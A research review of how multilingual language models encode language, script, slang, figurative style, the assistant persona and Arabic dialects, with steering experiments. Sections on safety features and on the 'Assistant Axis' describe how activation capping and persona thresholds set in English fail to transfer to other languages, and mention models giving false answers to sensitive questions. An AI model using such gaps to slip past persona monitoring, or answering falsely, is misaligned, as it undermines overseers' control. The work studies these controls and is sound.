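Erasure tests this more directly. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, averaged activations for each of 11 languages and found a subspace that captures how the averages differ. They removed this subspace from the middle layers of ten models and restored language information in higher layers. Accuracy on school mathematics problems, averaged over the languages, rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points in every model, so solving the problems evidently doesn't depend on what they removed. When they removed more of the subspace, the models increasingly replied in English whatever the language of the question. Removal in the upper layers damaged the output language most. The languages formed less distinct clusters after erasure, but a probe might still be able to tell them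 apart.

### Language or alphabet?

Features that seem to identify a language may also be responding to its script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for neurons and SAE features that respond mainly to one language, then converted the same sentences into the Latin alphabet and searched again. For languages normally written in other scripts, the Jaccard similarity between the two sets (the number of members in both sets divided by the number in either) was typically below 0.3. The new sets also had almost no overlap with those for English, so the set for Hindi in Latin letters resembled neither the set for Hindi in its usual script nor the set for English.

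Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the overlap often exceeded 0.7. Many units that researchers would label "Hindi" may therefore respond more to Hindi's script than to its grammar. Automatic conversion to Latin letters exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because its spellings differ from those people use when they type Hindi that way.

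The 200-language classifier's scores fit this account. Thai, the only language in the data written in the Thai script, scored 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer, while Hindi, which shares Devanagari with several others, scored about 0.76. But script can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier scored at least 0.93 for both Spanish and Portuguese, which share the Latin script.

Some sentences are valid in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana". Martins and Dunn tested 70 such strings and concluded that the model leans towards Spanish, but the results in their table are more mixed. In the middle layer, 77% of the strings were closest to the Portuguese average, and in the last layer 68% were closest to the French average, although none could be French. Most strings with clear Portuguese context were also closest to French in the last layer. The averages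 came from parliamentary speech and the strings from news, so differences between the two kinds of text may have shifted the distances.

### The angles between languages

Marinov and colleagues studied the geometry of four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each of the 28 language pairs, they collected word translations that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, subtracted one word's output-token vector from the other's, and averaged the differences. They also included three non-linguistic contrasts, such as male versus female.

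To check that a direction didn't just reflect the particular word pairs used to compute it, they left out one pair, recomputed the direction from the rest, and measured how far the omitted pair's difference extended along it. Random word pairs averaged about zero, while most translations scored clearly higher. The signal was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

They then compared the directions under the causal inner product. Some overlap is expected when two directions share a language. If every language had its own vector of length 1, all at right angles, English-to-French would be f − e and English-to-German would be g − e. Both contain −e, so their cosine similarity would be 0.5. English-to-French and Spanish-to-Dutch share no language, so their cosine similarity would be 0. The results broadly follow this pattern, with values near zero for most pairs with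 no shared language.

Whitening alone could produce those near-zero values, so the exceptions are more informative. They tend to involve related languages. For example, the Italian-to-Portuguese direction partly separated French Wikipedia text from Spanish, although it was built from neither language, while the male-to-female direction did not separate them. Directions involving German also overlapped with one for capital letters, presumably because German capitalises its nouns, so not all of the overlap is about language itself.

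Within each family, the languages form what the paper calls a simplex-like structure. Three languages make a triangle and four make a tetrahedron, and more closely related languages are nearer together. The Germanic tetrahedron is also roughly at right angles to a direction for the Germanic family, which would let a model store "Germanic" separately from "Dutch rather than Swedish". The shape and the right angles are weak evidence for this hierarchy of families and languages, since any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and whitening makes right angles common. The distances between languages are better evidence.

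Adding a language direction to an activation shifted the next-token probabilities towards the intended language, and larger additions generally shifted them more. However, this gave little control over generated text. One reason may be that the directions came from single-token words, while sentences contain many words that the model splits into several tokens. The experiments also tested few layers and strengths, so others might give better control.

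The family pattern extends beyond output-token vectors and the Latin alphabet. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a test of language steering in 32 languages, computed difference-of-means vectors in the residual stream, and the Romance, Germanic and Slavic languages each formed a cluster. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tested the practical effect of this closeness on mathematics problems in 12 languages. Steering with a language's own vector gave an average accuracy of 65.9%, compared with 63.6% for the nearest language's vector, 62.4% for a random direction and 62.1% for the farthest language's vector. The nearest language's vector thus provided about a third of the own vector's advantage over a random direction.

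### Switching the output language

Steering inside the model controls language much better than the output-vector experiments suggest. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested seven models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. It identified the directions along which activations on parallel sentences in two languages varied most, then chose the one that best separated the languages. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English towards Chinese at one layer made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese. A random vector of the same length produced only 2.7%, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect.

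Removing the direction had less effect than adding it. With prompts that normally gave 89% Chinese characters, removal in the early and middle layers changed little, and the share dropped to 18% only with removal at the last layer. The model must hold information about language outside this one direction. Steering towards English also worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than steering away from it in all eight combinations of model and language pair that Srivastav compared, so a symmetric language axis would be too simple a description of these models. Chinese and Spanish showed no such consistent asymmetry.

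A direction that identifies a language accurately can be poor at steering a model to produce it. In *CLaS-Bench*, linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. But steering along the probes' weights scored only 48.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines using the right language with giving a relevant answer. Difference-of-means vectors scored 84.5, and asking for the language in the prompt scored about 67. The gap was larger for Greek, where the probe's direction scored 9 and the difference-of-means vector scored 88. Difference-of-means steering still largely failed for Tibetan and Maltese, with scores of 8.5 and 15.6.

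*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* takes a different approach. Instead of adding a vector, it overwrites a few entries of the activation:

1. Average the activations on about 50 sentences in the target language, at a middle layer and at the last layer.
2. Find the 400 entries that differ most between the two averages, out of 4,096 or 5,120.
3. While the model processes an English prompt, replace those entries at one layer with the target language's last-layer averages, multiplied by a chosen strength.

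A variant compares English with the target language at the last layer instead. The test prompts asked for a translation without naming the language, so only the intervention determined which language to use. BLEU, in the last column, measures word overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100 and is calculated only for replies in the right language.

| Model | Replies in the target language | BLEU |
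|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 91.1% | 18.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.9% | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.9% | 20.7 |
| Aya 23 8B | 55.6% | 16.5 |

An earlier method that switches individual neurons on and off produced the target language less often than the new method on Llama 2 7B (72.3%) but had a higher BLEU score (21.8). The new method showed the same trade-off as its interventions got stronger, producing the target language more reliably but translating less well. At high strength, for example, it translated the "chain" in "chain store" too literally into Chinese.

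Although the paper calls the 400 entries language-specific, languages share many of them. Chinese and Japanese share 193, and French and Spanish share 152. Two random sets of 400 out of 4,096 would share about 39. Even French and Japanese share 88, perhaps because the first step compares two layers and so also picks up changes that occur regardless of language.

Lopo and colleagues change a model's output language by steering its middle layer. To get a vector for each language, they compress the activations to the 100 dimensions that best separate languages, average them by language, and convert the averages back to the original dimensions. They then subtract the source language's vector and add the target's. On a test of whether Qwen2.5-0.5B kept to the requested language, steering raised the pass rate from 29% to 79% for the base model and from 63% to 82% for the instruction-tuned version.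 The base model's vectors worked as well in the instruction-tuned version as that version's own, so instruction tuning had left the language directions largely intact.

It is less clear how much meaning survives. Native speakers rated a sample of 30 replies on scales from 1 to 5. When steering made the model answer Indonesian questions in English, relevance averaged 2.3, compared with 3.5 for ordinary English answers to English questions. One Indonesian prompt asked for a letter to a lawyer about a red-light ticket, and the English reply was about a tug of war between two candidates. Steered Indonesian answers to English questions were more relevant than the model's ordinary Indonesian answers (2.5 compared with 1.5), probably because the model handles English questions better. The model is so weak that it is hard to tell errors caused by steering apart from its ordinary mistakes.

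Srivastav provides a better comparison, using 200 school science questions in English. Qwen 3.5-2B answered 92% correctly without intervention and 85.5% when the prompt asked for Chinese. Moderate steering produced Chinese reasoning in 98% of cases and correct answers in 80.5%. Most of that loss came from replies without a valid final answer; among replies that had one, 92.5% were right. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers. In this model, steering could change the language while largely preserving the reasoning, but only within a limited range of strengths.

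### Safety features that carry a language

Language can also be entangled with a model's behaviour. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) examined this with SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using the same sensitive questions in eight languages. For each language, it selected the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best distinguished that language from the others. It chose the harm-predicting features within one language at a time, so differences in how often the languages received harmful answers couldn't by themselves make the two sets overlap.

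The study measured the overlap between harm features and language features in two ways. Jaccard similarity is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, so two sets of five with one feature in common score 1/9, or 0.11. The second measure matches each harm feature to the language feature that adds the most similar direction to the residual stream, then averages the cosine similarities of these pairs. For Hindi in the late layers of Qwen, the Jaccard similarity was only 0.09 but the directional measure was 0.57, the highest in the study, because the sets contained mostly different features that pushed the activation in similar directions.

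In Llama and Qwen, the directional overlap was greatest in the late layers (averaging 0.30 and 0.34), where the features that predicted harmful answers were also most informative. In Gemma, the overlap fell in the late layers to between 0.08 and 0.13, and for six of the eight languages the two sets had no features in common. Gemma's values still exceed the roughly 0.02 expected from random directions, although SAE features aren't random directions. The difference between models may be partly due to the SAEs, because Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own for Llama and Qwen but used Google's published ones, which have a different design, for Gemma.

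The overlap affected steering. Intervening on the Hindi harm features reduced harmful answers in all three models. In Llama and Qwen it also made replies substantially less likely to stay in Hindi, while Gemma's remained mostly in Hindi. The directional overlap at the relevant layers was 0.52 in Llama, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.04 in Gemma. The side effect appeared in the two models where the overlap would lead us to expect it, but three models are too few to establish a general rule.

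In another experiment, swapping safety features between Vietnamese and Chinese left Llama's output language almost unchanged but moved much of Qwen's output out of Vietnamese. When the researchers used only safety features orthogonal to the language features, the replies stayed in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by 12.4% instead of 20.4%.

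## Do a style and a persona keep the same direction when the language changes?

Suppose a company computes a casual-minus-formal vector from English text and adds it to the activations of a chatbot replying in Thai. If the model's activations are sums of separate vectors for Thai and casual tone, the English vector should make the Thai reply more casual. If the model learned casual Thai separately from casual English, the vector might do nothing, or it might pull the reply towards English. Personas raise the same problem, because researchers usually compute persona directions from English text too.

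Languages have directions of their own, but a model that marks every Thai sentence as Thai could still represent casualness differently in each language. One way to test this is to compute the style direction within each language and compare the directions. Subtracting formal Thai from casual Thai cancels whatever all Thai text has in common, so the language vectors alone can't explain an angle between the Thai and English style directions.

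### Slang in English, Hebrew and Russian

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) tested for slang using words that have both a literal and a slang sense. "Fire" is literal in a sentence about a fire in London and slang in "That movie was straight fire". Native speakers chose 130 such terms in English, 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian, and the researchers collected about 8,600 sentences containing them. GPT-4o-mini labelled each use as slang or literal. A feature that only detects the word "fire" would be active equally often in both groups, so it would not be mistaken for a feature that detects slang.

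The study then looked for slang features in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a model from Google:

1. Run the model on each sentence and record the activations at the tokens of the ambiguous word, at layers 9 and 20.
2. Convert each activation into features with a published SAE, whose dictionary has 131,072 of them.
3. For each feature i in each language, calculate how much more often it is active on slang:

dᵢ = P(feature i is active | slang) − P(feature i is active | literal)

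4. Keep the 100 features with the highest scores in each language, and count how many appear on more than one list.

| Features appearing on | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| all three lists | 9 | 10 |
| exactly two lists | 32 | 30 |
| one list only | 209 | 210 |

Some features are active so often that they could appear in several lists by chance. Three random sets of 100 features don't account for this and would almost never share a member, so they are too easy a baseline. Kialy and colleagues therefore shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language and repeated the count 10,000 times. The shuffled lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than 7, so the 9 and 10 shared features found with the real labels are very unlikely to be due to chance.

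The table shows that Gemma has some features that track slang in three quite different languages, so it cannot have learned each language's slang in isolation. But at both layers, about 84% of the 250 features on the lists belong to only one language, so most of what distinguishes slang from literal use in this model seems language-specific.

That 84% is probably too high, for two reasons. The researchers chose different words in each language, and with only 15 Russian terms, a feature that responds to the slang sense of one common word can reach the Russian list. The count doesn't separate features specific to one word from features specific to Russian. The cut-off at 100 also hides some sharing, because a feature can miss a language's top 100 and still affect informality there. When Kialy and colleagues steered with features that appeared on exactly two lists, formality fell in the third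 language as well.

The shared features also point in different directions, though they are weakly aligned. At layer 20, the average cosine similarity between them is 0.152. This is well above the roughly 0.02 they have with random features, but it still means they are nearly perpendicular.

To steer the model, the researchers averaged the ten shared directions from layer 20 into one vector and added it at every generated token, at six strengths. The model completed 20 sentence openings, such as "I think that...", in nine languages. Six of the languages (German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic) weren't used to choose the features. GPT-4o-mini scored the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. In those six languages, average formality fell from 0.548 with the strongest formal steering to 0.245 with the strongest informal steering. The correlation between steering strength and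 formality ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese, about the same as in English. Random features didn't reproduce the effect.

The informal completions often used local slang instead of translated English. After an opening about a movie, the Russian text called the movie a *bomba* (a blast), while the English text said it was "so good". This suggests that the vector promotes informality in general and that later layers determine the specific words.

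The shared core may also encode enthusiasm. The paper's examples of slang, including "fire", "sick" and a Hebrew word for "awesome", are mostly praise, while the literal senses of these words are neutral or unpleasant. A feature for enthusiastic approval would therefore score well in all three languages, and the steered completions about the movie are enthusiastic. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that slang and literal uses can differ in meaning and emotion, and they doubt that register can ever be fully separated from either. Comparing slang praise with formal praise would at least show how much of the shared core depends on approval.

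The core also leans towards English. About half of the shared features promote recognisably informal words, and the examples are English, such as "dudes" and "vibes". Around 10% of steered completions switched out of the target language, usually into English. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that their "language-agnostic" features may partly work as an English-centred hub. The formality scores are also uncertain. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with human ratings in only four of the nine languages, where the correlation was 0.62.

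### Metaphors, idioms and irony

Idioms and sarcasm should be harder to transfer than casual tone, because they rely on set phrases and local conventions. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in four models and six languages in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*. For each language and figure of speech, they computed a difference-of-means vector from up to 500 figurative examples and as many literal image captions. They then added this vector while the model continued a caption in a different language, using a prompt that didn't mention figurative language.

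Across 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure, steering raised the share of continuations with the intended figure from 12.1% to 20.4%. There was a statistically significant increase in 233 combinations and a significant decrease in 6.

| Figure | Without steering | With another language's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2% | 49.4% |
| Idiom | 5.8% | 11.4% |
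| Irony | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Sarcasm | 1.3% | 2.3% |

In one case, a vector derived from Spanish idioms led Llama 3.1 8B to write in English that a young baseball player "grinned from ear to ear". As with slang, the model expressed the style in the target language's own phrases.

Image captions differ from tweets and literary sentences in more than figurativeness, so these vectors may partly reflect those other differences. When Liu and colleagues replaced the captions with literal sentences from the figurative datasets, the average gain across languages remained positive in Qwen3-8B, the model they tested. However, vectors averaged from other figures of speech, such as idiom and irony when the target was metaphor, also increased the target figure on average. So some of what transfers is probably a general tendency towards expressive writing.

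Transfer was also lopsided. In Qwen3-8B, vectors from Bengali raised figurative writing in other languages by an average of 18.9 percentage points, while vectors from other languages lowered it in Bengali by 0.6 points. The angle between two vectors can't explain this, because it is the same in both directions. A likelier reason is that Qwen3-8B is bad at writing figurative Bengali. Even when explicitly prompted for the figure, it produced it in only 20.8% of Bengali replies, compared with 61.1% for Ministral 3 8B, which both Bengali vectors and vectors from other languages could steer. A failed transfer may therefore show only that the model can't produce the style in that language.

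### The assistant and its opposite

Chat models have a default persona, the helpful assistant, which developers create by further training after the model has learned to predict text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates this persona from all others. They instructed three models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked each role the same 240 questions. A judge model identified the replies that were fully in character. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of those replies to get one vector per role, and did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

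axis = average default activation − average of the role vectors

This is a difference-of-means vector that contrasts the assistant with the other roles. It is close to the direction along which the role vectors vary most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Evaluators and consultants lie near the assistant's end, and bards and ghosts lie near the other.

The axis connects persona with style. Steering Llama and Gemma far from the assistant's end made their writing theatrical and mystical. The axis also relates to human roles, not only to being an AI. When Lu and colleagues added it to models without chat training, the text more often described helpful people, such as therapists and consultants. The chat persona seems to build on human characters the model had already learned from text.

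Lu and colleagues used the axis to keep models in character. Models tended to drift away from the assistant's end in conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature. Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for how far an activation h extends along the axis v (scaled to length 1):

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the minimum, τ, is 10 and an activation extends 7 along the axis, the formula adds 3 units of v. If it already extends 12, the formula changes nothing. With τ set at the 25th percentile of values from a large set of default and role-playing replies, capping reduced harmful replies to persona-based prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. Both the axis and τ came from English text.

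### One assistant or thirty-one?

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the extraction separately in 31 languages, mainly in Qwen3-32B. They used 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, translated by GPT-5.6 Sol. With this smaller set, two independent English runs gave axes with a cosine similarity of 0.969, so that is about the highest value to expect between two languages.

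The actual cosine similarities with the English axis were much lower, averaging 0.743 across the 30 other languages and ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The similarity rose with a language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text, with a correlation of 0.774. Languages with over 1% of the pages averaged 0.846, those with 0.1–1% averaged 0.777, and those with less averaged 0.577. The length of the axis correlated more strongly with web share (0.904), so the default and role-playing states are further apart in languages with more web text.

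Most of the axes still seem to concern advice and assistance, even where the angles are large. Yoo and colleagues used a method that estimates which words a direction makes the model more likely to produce. In 26 of the 31 languages, the first word it selected was "recommendations" or "policies", though the word lists are noisy.

Chinese is an exception. It has one of the largest shares of web text among the languages tested, yet its axis has a cosine similarity of only 0.621 with the English one, the lowest of any language in its tier. Its average similarity with the other 29 axes is 0.509, while those 29 average 0.785 with each other. The Chinese axis is also the longest, so Qwen distinguishes the assistant from other characters especially sharply in Chinese, but along an unusual direction. Qwen's maker, Alibaba, is a Chinese company, so the model probably saw more Chinese text than Common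 Crawl's figures suggest. Yoo and colleagues suggest that rule-following is a larger part of the assistant persona in Chinese, and point to evidence that Qwen3 models refuse or give false answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Their explanation is speculative, but the exception shows that plentiful training text isn't enough to align a persona's direction with the English one.

### Noise, translation and failed role-play

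Low cosine similarities could also come from a poor measurement, especially in languages that the model handles badly. Random noise is the easiest explanation to check. Two Swahili runs agreed with each other at 0.886, less than the English runs did but far more than Swahili agreed with English. If the noise in different runs is independent, one can estimate the similarity of the noiseless axes by dividing the measured value by the square root of the product of the two agreements:

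0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

Noise therefore explains very little of the gap.

Repeated runs don't test the translations, however, because a mistranslated prompt would affect both runs in the same way. No human checked the translations, and errors are most likely in the languages with the least web text, so mistranslation would produce the same trend. The Chinese result is some evidence against this explanation, since a leading model is unlikely to translate badly into Chinese. But the paper also reports that the 29 languages other than English and Chinese average 0.785 with each other and only about 0.75 with English. Translation could explain this gap, because only the English prompts were original and shared traces of machine translation could have made the other languages more similar. The English persona might also differ because developers train it more heavily. Prompts that native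 speakers write from scratch would help distinguish these explanations.

Failed role-play is a more serious concern. Qwen stayed fully in character in 82% of replies in the languages with the most web text, but in only 38% in those with the least. The main analysis excluded the failures, so it estimated the low-resource axes from fewer roles, and perhaps from the easier ones. Yoo and colleagues therefore repeated it with every reply included. This made the number of roles equal again, but including the failures would by itself tend to shorten the low-resource axes. Although the two versions have different weaknesses, both gave a correlation of 0.774 between web share and similarity to English, so failed role-play is unlikely to be the main cause of that correlation.

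Tokenisation explains part of the result. Models split text in rarer languages into more, shorter tokens, and averaging over so many tokens could distort the axis. When Yoo and colleagues put web share and tokens per character into the same regression, both predicted similarity to English about equally well. Adding a measure of how closely a language's basic vocabulary resembles English did not significantly improve the prediction once they had accounted for web share.

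The size of the difference also depends on the method. Yoo and colleagues computed a second set of vectors that contrasted the assistant with five roles from the far end of the axis. For the languages with the least web text, these vectors had an average similarity of 0.713 with the English version, compared with 0.577 for the Assistant Axis. The ranking of the three tiers stayed the same. The correlation with web share also appeared in Gemma 2 27B (0.834) and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B (0.482). So the trend is fairly solid, but a figure such as 0.378 is specific to one model, one layer and one way of extracting the axis.

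### A threshold set in English

Even if the axis pointed the same way in every language, a threshold on it might not transfer between languages. Yoo and colleagues measured how far the average default reply in each language extends along the English axis, and compared this with the minimum set by Lu and colleagues. Only English was above the minimum. The other 30 languages fell below it, so capping would alter the model's ordinary behaviour in them even if its persona had not drifted. The change would be largest in the languages with the least web text.

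Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model's default state in these languages is already closer to playing a role, but the position of the default reply can't establish this because it includes the language vector. If writing in Tamil moves every activation back along the axis by the same amount, the Tamil default can fall below the minimum and still be just as far from Tamil role-playing. A dialect can similarly push every text past a formality probe's cut-off. The shorter axes are better evidence that the assistant is less distinct in low-resource languages, because a constant shift doesn't change their length.

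Under either explanation, a developer who wants to monitor or cap a persona in Tamil needs to set the threshold using Tamil replies, whether or not the persona's direction changes with the language.

### Why a vector can work at the wrong angle

Personality can nevertheless carry over from one language to another. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English dialogues that showed a high or low level of one trait. They subtracted the original model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from those of each copy, and added the resulting vector to Korean and Chinese versions of the same model. They interviewed the models with a standard personality questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. The high-extraversion vector raised the Korean model's score from 3.15 to 4.44 and the Chinese model's from 2.25 to 3.75. The low-extraversion vector lowered the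 scores much less, to 3.00 and 2.13.

These vectors are changes to the weights, which can affect many layers and directions at once, so their success doesn't show that extraversion has one direction in all three languages. Persona vectors, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes as patterns of activity that control a character trait, are closer to the steering vectors discussed so far. Yoo and colleagues cite Kim and Kang (2026), where a vector for an "evil" persona transferred better from high-resource to low-resource languages than the other way round. The Assistant Axis also transfers between languages. In Qwen3-32B, steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis increased harmful replies by only about two percentage points more than steering along the English axis.

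This seems to conflict with the large angles between the axes, but a vector doesn't need to point in exactly the right direction to have an effect. Take a language whose axis has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the English one, close to the average. A step of length 1 along the English axis then moves the activation 0.74 along the language's own axis and

√(1 − 0.74²) ≈ 0.67

sideways, at a right angle to it. If the sideways part has little effect on the output, the English vector simply works at 74% strength, and a step of 1.35 makes up the difference. For Swahili, at 0.378, the same correction takes a step of 2.65, which also moves the activation 2.45 sideways. With such a large sideways movement, the model is more likely to change in ways that nobody intended or to stop writing coherently.

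An experiment by Liu and colleagues on their figurative vectors comes close to testing whether the sideways part matters. For each target language, they averaged the vectors from the other languages. They then removed the part of the target language's own vector that lay along this average, and scaled the remainder to full length. If languages share the component that produces the figure, the average should steer well and the remainder should not. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B produced the intended figure, averaged over the figures available for each language.

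| Language | No steering | Own vector | Average of the others | Remainder of own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2% | 21.9% | 29.8% | 8.6% |
| German | 7.8% | 20.2% | 27.7% | 11.4% |
| Spanish | 5.4% | 12.9% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Chinese | 14.7% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 24.2% |
| Italian | 7.6% | 23.2% | 16.7% | 19.5% |
| Bengali | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

English, German and Spanish fit the prediction well. Simple geometry can explain why vectors from other languages steer English better than its own vector does. Suppose each language's vector is the sum of a shared part and a language-specific part, with all these parts at right angles to one another, and that any two languages' vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Each vector then has a cosine similarity of √0.74 ≈ 0.86 with the shared part. Averaging five vectors raises this to about 0.97, because the language-specific parts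 partly cancel. If only the shared part affects the output, the average of five other languages' vectors steers a language better than its own vector does.

The remainders for Chinese and Italian, however, still steer strongly, so their vectors must contain something useful that the average lacks. This could be a figurative style specific to the language or a property of the dataset, since each language's examples came from different sources. Across all four models, the remainder steered less well than the full vector in every language, but it still beat no steering in 52 of 88 combinations of model, language and figure. Figurative style therefore has the same structure as slang in Gemma, with a shared part that transfers and a part particular to each language's vector that sometimes also matters.

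A high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee transfer. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) computed a positive-minus-negative vector for each of several languages from lists of emotional words. Sentiment is closer to content than to style, but the method is the same. Although the English and Javanese vectors were almost parallel in all three models, the English vector worked far better in English than in Javanese. A continuation counted as a success if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the right language.

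| Model | Cosine similarity, English and Javanese | Success in English | Success in Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.983 | 95.0% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.912 | 44.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.968 | 66.4% | 4.7% |

Laurent and colleagues attribute part of the failure to vector length, which cosine similarity ignores. In Llama, the Javanese vector was less than 5 units long, while the Chinese one reached about 24. A vector long enough for English or Chinese could push Javanese activations far outside their normal range, and strong steering did produce incoherent text. But length can't explain the whole failure, because in Hausa, another low-resource language, shortening Gemma's English vector to the length of a multilingual one raised success only from 54.6% to 56.1%. It probably matters more that the models perform poorly in these languages.

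The near-perfect alignment may also be less informative than it looks. The word lists were automatic translations of one English list, which makes similar vectors more likely. The similarities also appear to have been computed on the full vectors, although the researchers steered only selected entries in each activation. In Gemma, the steered part of the vector had a length of roughly 500, while the full vector had a length of more than 10,000. A part with a twentieth of the total length contributes only 1/400 of the squared length, so the steered entries could be at right angles in two languages while the full vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.9975.

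## Is a dialect represented as a language, a style or a group of speakers?

Dialect is the hardest of these attributes to classify. African American English has its own grammar, as a language does. Many readers also hear it as casual, as if it were a style, and many draw conclusions about who is speaking. A model could represent the dialect as a language, a style, a group of speakers, or any combination of these, and a probe would distinguish it from standard English in every case.

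In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) trained probes to tell whether a reasoning problem was written in African American English or Standard American English, and they were right at least 99% of the time in nine models. Their accuracy stayed above 86% when the models read the text one character at a time, so the probes don't depend only on how a model splits unusual spellings into tokens. Writing the problems in African American English lowered the models' own accuracy in solving them by 3.1 percentage points. Typing errors and translations lowered it by at most 1.2 points, although they moved the final activations further from those for the standard version than the dialect did. The models therefore don't seem to treat the dialect as just another kind of misspelt English.

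### Dialect neurons in Arabic

Arabic speakers grow up with a regional dialect and learn Modern Standard Arabic at school, mainly for news, official documents and other formal writing. The choice between the two therefore carries information about both region and formality. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) studied two models built for Arabic, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, using parallel sentences in Modern Standard Arabic and the dialects of Cairo, Rabat, Beirut, Aleppo, Doha and Riyadh.

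They first looked for neurons, the individual units inside a layer, that respond to particular varieties. (Other researchers have used the same method to look for culture.) For each neuron, they measured how often it was active in each variety, scaled the seven values so that they added up to 1, and calculated the entropy of the resulting shares p:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

A neuron that is equally active in all seven varieties has an entropy of log 7 ≈ 1.95. The entropy is 1.79 if the neuron is equally active in the six dialects but inactive in the standard, and 0 if it is active only in Cairo. Elozeiri and colleagues kept neurons with entropy in the lowest 1% that were also among the most active 5% for at least one variety.

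These neurons were mostly in late layers. In ALLaM, about 70% were in layers 29–31 of 32. The average Jaccard similarity between a dialect's set and the standard's was 0.09 in ALLaM and 0.14 in Fanar, compared with 0.40 and 0.55 between two dialects. In both models, then, the dialects' sets overlap more with one another than with the standard's. Shared neurons for informality could explain this pattern, but so could words and grammar that the dialects share and the standard lacks.

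The researchers steered the models by multiplying the neurons' activity by 2 in ALLaM and by 4 in Fanar. They compared this with a difference-of-means vector (dialect minus standard), which they added at one layer for the first 30 tokens of the reply. A classifier scored each reply by multiplying the probability that it was dialectal by the probability that it was in the right dialect. When the prompt was already in Egyptian Arabic, neuron steering raised ALLaM's score from 0.31 to 0.47 and the vector raised it to 0.51. Asking for Egyptian Arabic without steering gave 0.63.

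When the prompt was in Modern Standard Arabic, neuron steering scored zero. Steering with the vector could still make the models produce a dialect, but less reliably. ALLaM scored 0.22 for Egyptian and 0.29 for Moroccan, while Fanar scored only 0.06 and 0.10. Neither model produced much Saudi Arabic.

Elozeiri and colleagues explain the difference by how little of the vector the neurons can reproduce. Each neuron adds its own direction to the residual stream, and S is the space that the selected neurons' directions span. The measure of coverage is

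coverage = |projection of v onto S|² / |v|²

The overlap ranged from 5% to 21%. These percentages are of squared length, so 21% means that the best reconstruction from the neurons has a cosine similarity of about 0.46 with the full vector. Some of this overlap would occur with any neurons. For Moroccan Arabic in ALLaM, the selected neurons covered 19.3% of the vector, and random sets of the same size from the same layers covered 18.9%. In Fanar, the selected neurons covered more of the vector than random ones did for every dialect.

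Low coverage supports the view that most of the dialect vector lies outside these neurons, but multiplying their activity by 2 or 4 may have failed on standard prompts simply because those prompts barely activate them, which leaves their activity low even after multiplication. Setting the neurons to their usual values in dialect text would be a fairer comparison with the vector, which the researchers add regardless of the prompt. It would also be closer to the methods that have switched a model's output language by changing a small number of neurons or entries.

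### A dialect vector or a formality vector?

Eight annotators, two for each dialect, rated replies to dialect prompts on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The table shows average ratings with and without the steering vector.

| Model and dialect | Authenticity of dialect | Formality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 2.9 → 4.3 | 3.2 → 1.8 | 4.5 → 4.4 |
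| ALLaM, Moroccan | 2.4 → 3.8 | 4.2 → 3.7 | 4.3 → 3.8 |
| ALLaM, Saudi | 1.7 → 3.4 | 4.4 → 3.0 | 4.9 → 4.9 |
| ALLaM, Syrian | 2.6 → 4.0 | 3.2 → 1.9 | 4.6 → 4.6 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 1.1 → 3.4 | 5.0 → 2.4 | 4.8 → 4.3 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 1.5 → 3.3 | 4.3 → 2.7 | 3.9 → 2.2 |
| Fanar, Saudi | 1.1 → 1.1 | 4.7 → 4.6 | 4.9 → 4.8 |
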